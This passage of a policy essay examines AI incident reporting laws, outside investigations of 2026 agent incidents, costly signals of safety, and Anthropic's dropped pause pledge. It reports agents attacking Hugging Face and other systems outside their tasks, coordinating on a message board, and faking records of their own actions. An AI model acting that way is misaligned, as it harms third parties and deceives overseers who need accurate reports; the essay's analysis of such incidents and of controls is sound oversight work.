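| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | When the developer learns of the incident |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Not specified |
| EU code of practice, which developers may choose to sign | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 to 15 days for other serious incidents | When the developer learns that its model was involved |

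These rules might not have required many of the 2026 cases to be reported. California's law covers the theft of a model or loss of control over it only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The July agents came closest to meeting that definition. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only in small experiments. Lawyers could disagree about whether this met the definition. Google's break-ins in May almost certainly did not meet it.

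In California and New York, and under the EU code, the deadline for reporting an incident depends on what the developer knows. A developer that reads its transcripts every day must report quickly, while one that never reads them may never have to report. A strict deadline therefore gives developers another reason not to look for incidents, unless regulators also require them to look. An outside auditor could choose a random sample of runs each quarter, and the developer would have to publish the sample size and method with the results.

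These laws also require developers to report to governments, so a developer whose agents had entered the website could meet every deadline in the table without telling the site's owner. A separate duty to warn victims would fix this.

California's law makes it somewhat less risky for companies to report incidents. It exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and from 2027 officials will publish an annual summary that doesn't name companies. The law also protects employees who work on managing catastrophic risks from retaliation if they report serious dangers.

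On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting programme the following year. Pilots had reason to be wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names before sharing the lessons. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, but it doesn't protect people who commit crimes or cause accidents. The programme has received more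 than two million reports. NASA warns that, because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports about a problem doesn't measure how common it is.

A similar programme for AI would suit people like the OpenAI team that saw agents online in late May. They could have described what they saw to a neutral body without proving it was dangerous, and another developer might have checked its own package service that week. But removing names would hide less than it does in aviation, because there are tens of thousands of airline pilots and only a handful of frontier developers. Readers could often guess which company a report came from, so protection from punishment would matter more than anonymity. That protection should depend on the company warning any victims, because an organisation couldn't learn from an anonymised report that it needs to change its passwords.

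### What outside investigators may examine

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research see far more than any journalist could, but it decided where they could look. Wijk and colleagues note that virtually all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later, so in effect they studied only the week of 7 to 13 July.

They established that about 1,200 agents used the message board that week and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. But the agreement with OpenAI left out the events of May and 19 July. It also ruled out assessing whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

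The investigators studied that week because an attack had happened in it, so its rate of misbehaviour was probably higher than in an ordinary week. A total based on that week alone would be too low, because it would leave out everything before and after. The findings are reliable evidence of what the July agents did, but they don't show that the attack was an isolated event.

The choice of transcripts can distort findings in the same way. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Most agents in such a sample will look like attackers, because OpenAI selected for those signs. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. Wijk and colleagues say the additional visits led them to expand and revise their report significantly.

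The investigators admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for disclosing the pressure. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure, because a developer could no longer respond to a harsh report by keeping the investigators out next time.

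METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At OpenAI, investigators interviewed nine researchers but could not run the main model behind the attack, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible way to contain the model, but it kept investigators from testing what the model would do in other situations. A developer could contain a model and still allow this testing by letting investigators run one copy in a sealed environment.

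Anthropic's agreement with METR allows more time and access than OpenAI's. It initially lasts eight weeks, compared with six days at OpenAI, and either side can propose an extension. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The prospect of an outside investigation had already helped expose the fourth incident, because Anthropic's staff found the transcripts containing it while gathering files for METR.

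## Whether a control must cost something to mean something

Anthropic's search for its own incidents brought it bad publicity, and OpenAI's pauses set back its research. Costs like these make it tempting to judge a safety control by how much it hurts. On this view, a developer that has never delayed a model has no real controls, while one that gives up a profitable launch must care about safety. The idea that a control which costs nothing isn't a real control combines three claims:

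- A real control must be able to change a decision.
- A control that changes decisions will sometimes impose a cost.
- The cost shows that the developer is sincere.

It is possible to accept that good controls usually cost something without accepting that the cost proves anything about the people who pay it.

### What a test is worth

Suppose that releasing a new model is worth 10, in whatever units the developer likes. There is a 5% chance that the model has a severe flaw, which would do 100 worth of harm after release. Releasing it untested is worth, on average,

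10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5.

Now suppose the developer has a test that catches 90% of flawed models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If it never releases a flagged model, there are four possible outcomes:

| Model | Result | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Passes, released | 0.855 | 10 | 8.55 |
| Safe | Flagged, held | 0.095 | 0 | 0 |
| Flawed | Flagged, held | 0.045 | 0 | 0 |
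| Flawed | Passes, released | 0.005 | −90 | −0.45 |

The total is 8.1, so the test adds 3.1. If the developer would release the model regardless of the result, the total is 5 again and the test adds nothing, however much it costs to run.

Changing the decision adds 3.1, which is the 4.05 saved by holding flawed models (0.045 × 90) minus the 0.95 lost by holding safe ones (0.095 × 10). The loss occurs because the test is imperfect. A perfect test would hold no safe models and would raise the total to 9.5.

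Lowering the cost of holds also improves the control. Suppose staff can repair or clear any flagged model at a cost of 1, instead of abandoning it. The total rises to 9.36, and the cost of wrongful holds falls from 0.95 to 0.095. The control is just as real as before, because the test still interrupts exactly the same releases.

An expensive control can also do more harm than good. If only 0.5% of models were flawed, releasing them untested would be worth 9.5. Using the original test and abandoning flagged models would reduce that to 8.91. The test is worth using only if more than about 1.2% of models are flawed.

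Even a worthwhile control may look like a nuisance to the people who work with it. In the original example, 14% of models get a flag, but only about a third of those are flawed, so about two out of three holds would delay a safe model. Holding is still the right decision, because releasing a flagged model would be worth 10 − 32 = −22 on average.

Outsiders can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a control because it has never stopped anything. If each model has a 14% chance of being flagged, ten in a row will all pass 22% of the time. Twenty passes in a row would be more suspicious, since the chance of that is about 5%. But staff who know a test is coming may fix faults beforehand, so even a strict test would rarely flag anything. Instead of counting holds, an outsider could ask which result would have stopped the last release, and whether anyone wrote that down before the test.

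### Costly signals

The best-known theory behind the claim that cost shows sincerity comes from economics. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can tell applicants apart before seeing them work. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. He assumes that education doesn't make anyone more productive, but that an amount *y* of it costs the less productive workers *y*, in money and effort, and the more productive workers only *y*/2.

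Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required amount of education, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers won't bother with education if

1 > 2 − *y\**,

which means that *y\** is more than 1. The more productive workers will get it if

2 − *y\**/2 > 1,

which means that *y\** is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. At 1.5, a less productive worker who got the education would be left with 0.5 after paying for it, so they settle for the wage of 1. A more productive worker is left with 1.25.

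The sorting works because education costs one group more than the other. If it cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing, however high that cost was.

Signals can also be wasteful. If a quarter of the workers are the less productive kind and nobody gets an education, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.75. With the education requirement at 1.5, the less productive workers end up with 1 and the others with 1.25, so both groups are worse off than without signalling.

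By the same reasoning, a delay shows that an AI developer is careful only if careful developers lose less by delaying than careless ones do. They might, because they also care about the harm a delay may prevent. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth 5, and a careful developer loses 3 by delaying while a careless one loses 8. Only the careful one will delay. But a careless developer whose model isn't finished, or whose new chips haven't arrived, might lose only 1 by waiting, in which case it would also announce a delay for safety.

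Spence limited his model to people who appear in a market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. The few frontier developers make announcements often, so they can also earn trust by making promises that outsiders can check and then keeping them.

Scholars of international relations use similar ideas to study how governments judge each other's intentions. Yarhi-Milo summarises the basic argument: a hostile government can do something that costs nothing as easily as a friendly one can, so the action reveals nothing about its plans. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied this literature to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It defines a costly signal as a statement or action whose sender will pay a price for backing down or breaking a promise, and describes four kinds:

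- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, that would be embarrassing to break.
- *Sunk costs* are paid at the start, for example to build testing facilities.
- *Instalment costs* continue into the future, as with regular checks on how a data centre uses its chips.
- *Reducible costs* are paid at the start, but the sender can recover them later. Research that makes a model's workings easier to understand may also improve the product.

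Quek (2020) tested all four mechanisms experimentally in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. Each could make a sender more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low. A developer may therefore be able to persuade people without a large, permanent sacrifice. However, these results concern whether observers believe a signal, and observers can believe an insincere one.

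CSET's example of instalment costs in the AI industry is Anthropic's first chatbot, Claude. Anthropic held it back until another company had released a similarly capable product, giving up possible income in the meantime. CSET interpreted this as a willingness to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that followed the release of ChatGPT. One of the paper's three authors, Helen Toner, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was praising a competitor. But CSET noted that Anthropic had explained the delay in the middle of a long document, where hardly anyone noticed it, so the signal could persuade few people despite its expense.

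Amodei has since said, according to NDTV, that Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT, and feared that releasing it would start an arms race. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that he also said Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the race began anyway. If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic made a sincere and expensive sacrifice that delayed the race by a few months at most.

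A signal can also be credible when it costs a sincere developer little, as long as it would cost an insincere one a lot. Suppose a developer deposits $100 million with an independent body at the start of a delay, and gets it back only if it finishes a published list of safety work. A developer that means to do the work has a 95% chance of finishing, so its expected loss is $5 million. One that doesn't has a 20% chance, so its expected loss is $80 million. If being believed is worth $50 million to each of them, only the sincere developer will make the deposit, and it will usually get the money back. Anthropic's disclosure of its pretraining delay in its share filing worked in a similar way.

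### What else a delay can mean

*Decoding Intentions* is mostly about how to send credible signals. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) pays more attention to how they go wrong. It considers how easily a company can send a signal without doing what the signal stands for, how context changes what a signal means, and how that meaning shifts once people have a reason to exploit it.

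Delaying a release can bring publicity, because news reports about a model too dangerous to release also advertise how capable it is. A reputation for caution can also attract customers, staff and friendly officials. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares Anthropic's promises with its finances. One binding commitment was in place when the company was worth $183 billion and was gone by the time it was worth $380 billion, and a call to slow down came three days after a call to go public. The author concedes that a timeline can't show intent, and the same dates would fit a sincere company whose circumstances had changed.

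A delay may also have a commercial reason, as it did when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's August pause may also have helped it keep staff. Several senior people had recently left, including the heads of safety systems and ethics. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but also that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. If the pause kept people who would have been expensive to replace, that saving offset part of its cost.

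Mixed motives like these make a delay weaker evidence of sincerity, but they needn't make it less useful. A company is more likely to keep up a practice that also suits its business than one that hurts it every time.

The developer can also waste the delay. Two weeks without a new product cost about the same whether staff spend them repairing a sandbox or waiting for the deadline, so outsiders can't tell from the cost how the time was used. Commenting on OpenAI's pause in August, Toner argued that the aim should be to give developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not to delay for a fixed period.

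A large loss may even be a sign of earlier neglect. A factory that closes for a month after a fire loses much more than one that installed sprinklers, but that doesn't make it safer. Part of what OpenAI lost in July and August came from isolating runs and extending monitoring in an emergency. It would have lost less by doing both beforehand.

### Cheap controls and expensive ones

OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in produced an example of a control that takes little effort. OpenAI tests research models with short, general system prompts, which are the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Its products use more detailed prompts, including some that encourage the model to stay within bounds, and a different harness, the software that connects the model to its tools.

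After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model working on ExploitGym attacks computer systems outside its task. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the production harness and prompt could reduce that tendency to less than 1% of its level with the simpler prompts. OpenAI already had this harness and prompt, which take very little computing power compared with its monitoring and don't delay a training run by two weeks.

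But the finding comes from preliminary experiments, and OpenAI says only that the tendency "can" fall this far. It has not published the underlying rates or the number of runs. The prompt and the harness changed together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

A prompt also influences what a model tries to do without limiting what it can do. Suppose 2% of 10,000 runs attack outside systems. A prompt that reduced this rate a hundredfold would cut the number of attacking runs from 200 to 2. But in July the agents shared their discoveries, so two might be enough to open a route for the rest. The developer would still need a sandbox and a way to stop the runs. A cautious prompt may also defeat the purpose of a capability test.

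OpenAI could just as easily have reduced the agents' motive to cheat by leaving out the 198 tasks, of ExploitGym's 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Some of these may be impossible. They made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Without them, OpenAI would have lost the chance to see a stronger model solve one. It is now training models to report that a task is broken or to stop safely.

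OpenAI also found that the attack came mainly from agents using extremely large amounts of reasoning. A lower limit on reasoning might have both reduced the danger and cut computing costs. But OpenAI would again have lost information, since it had allowed so much reasoning in order to find the models' maximum ability.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* helps explain why how much a developer gives up is a poor measure of its progress on safety. A developer can become safer by giving up more of a model's usefulness, or by finding methods that provide more safety for the same sacrifice. Someone who judges developers by their sacrifices will notice only the first kind of progress. Redwood Research also warns that a company under pressure from people with different beliefs will choose the measures that satisfy those people. Critics who reward visible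 sacrifice will therefore get it, whether or not it reduces the risk.

Even so, the author has become more interested in pushing companies to make larger sacrifices, and less in relying on a few employees to introduce measures that require little sacrifice. Some dangers can't be addressed without a large sacrifice. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, the only effective control may be not to train it.

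In ordinary software development, many companies require a manager or committee outside the team to approve each change to a live system. DORA, a research programme now owned by Google, surveys people who work in software about how their organisations approve changes. Its *Streamlining change approval* reports that organisations with heavy outside approval delivered software more slowly, and that DORA found no evidence that they had fewer failed changes.

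*Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reached a similar conclusion. It calls outside approval worse than having no approval process, in a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. According to *Management Practices for Software*, a set of study notes, the book compared four arrangements and found that teams performed better with peer review, where colleagues check each other's work, or with no approval process. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes made no significant difference.

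These studies measured how long a change took to reach users, how often teams released changes, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and what share of changes failed. They show correlations, and instability could lead to approvals rather than result from them. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals because their systems are unstable. If the companies with the most failures also create the most committees, those committees could prevent some failures and the companies might still look no better than the rest.

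The share of failed changes also barely reflects rare disasters. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a year and 10% of them fail. A committee that prevented one disaster every ten years would prevent one failure in 10,000 changes, lowering the rate from 10% to 9.99%. No survey would detect the difference, although that one disaster might matter more than all the other failures combined.

The research is therefore a good argument against sending every routine change through a committee, but a weak one against reviewing the release of a frontier model. Many decisions inside an AI company are closer to routine changes. Anthropic's reviewers, for example, have to approve a steady stream of new training tasks. DORA's advice would be to combine peer review with automatic tests and save closer scrutiny for the riskiest changes.

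Slow approval can also add risk, because teams bundle more changes into each release and a bigger release can do more damage. DORA also found that explaining the existing process more clearly improved performance. The OpenAI team that saw agents online in May might have gained more from a clear rule about whom to tell than from another layer of approval.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) looked like a clear case of tying hands. It described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the measures weren't ready. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, did not include the pledge.

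Anthropic argues in the new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge in anticipation of the problem. Anthropic co-founder Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

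Another reason is that raising the cost of a hold can weaken the test that triggers it. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that reaching a higher threshold could have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. In the earlier example, if staff who dread a hold find reasons to dismiss half of all flags, the test catches only 45% of flawed models and its total value falls from 8.1 to 6.55.

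The old pledge was also less firm than it sounded. At first, a footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people thought the pledge was unconditional, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

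Anthropic kept its existing protections and added some new commitments. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, including its reasons for continuing. It also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards, provided the cost is comparable.

Critics saw a loss of trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She also thinks its policy always paid too little attention to harm from today's chatbots.

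Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, were initially critical too. They point out that a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and might have pushed others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the release won't have the same effect. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and decided that an honest account of its limits was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. That seems right, since regulators and rivals may plan around a promise. The new reports still rely largely on the company's assessment of itself.

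On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models didn't need a pause as long as the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. OpenAI announced a pause four days later. Anyone who judged the companies by what they visibly gave up would have ranked OpenAI as more careful. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed pretraining, and by the same standard might have seemed the more careful company.

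The August statement could have been correct, because a developer with good enough safeguards doesn't need to pause. But Anthropic was judging its own safeguards, and its position was closer to OpenAI's than it appeared. At the end of the month, it disclosed that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

The November delay also shows that a company can slow down without a pledge, although in February outsiders lost a reason to expect it to.

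### Whether to slow down alone

Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, begins the case for restraint with the fact that safety research takes time. If developers are about to build something they can't control, slowing down may be the only way to avoid a catastrophe. He distinguishes two ways a developer can slow down alone. *Burning a lead* means using an advantage over rivals to spend longer on safety without falling behind. *Dropping out of the race* means slowing down even if rivals overtake it.

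A developer with a 12-week lead can delay six weeks for safety and still be ahead, but one with a four-week lead would end up two weeks behind. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally is therefore much stronger for long pauses, or for developers with small leads, than for a short delay by the leader.

People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks this may be too pessimistic. In his example, two countries could build AI far more capable than people. If your country builds it first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, it is 10%. To keep the example simple, suppose that your country always wins if it rushes:

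| | Rival rushes | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| You rush | 50% | 50% |
| You wait | 60% | 10% |

If the rival is going to rush, rushing cuts the risk from 60% to 50%. If the rival is going to wait, rushing raises it from 10% to 50%. The best choice depends on what you expect the rival to do. If *p* is the chance that the rival waits, waiting is safer when

0.10*p* + 0.60(1 − *p*) < 0.50,

which is true when *p* is more than 20%. If waiting together reduced the risk only to 40%, *p* would have to be more than 50%. These are illustrative figures, and they leave out each country's wish to be the one that shapes the future, which makes rushing more attractive.

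A visible delay can therefore do more than prove sincerity. If it persuades a rival that you are willing to wait, the rival is more likely to wait too. Assuming that rivals will always rush can make them more likely to do so. But Carlsmith accepts that some developers or governments may not believe in the danger at all. They would rush whatever anyone else did, and a delay would only help them catch up.

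Any developer that considers itself the most careful can use the argument against stopping unilaterally. If four developers each believe they are safer than the other three, at least three are wrong, but all four have a reason to continue.

The delays so far don't suggest that falling behind makes a developer irrelevant. Anthropic gave up an early lead in chatbots and was still building some of the most capable models four years later. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and launched Astra in early September. But both examples are companies that survived, and neither delay was long enough to show what would happen if a leading developer stopped for a year.

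Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic should then campaign harder for regulation, and Amodei did so later in the year. Carlsmith would make it illegal for a developer to proceed unless a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards. This would let the companies in one country slow down together, but countries would still face the same problem with each other. He is less hopeful about solving that, partly because a body strong enough to enforce restraint everywhere could become dangerously powerful.
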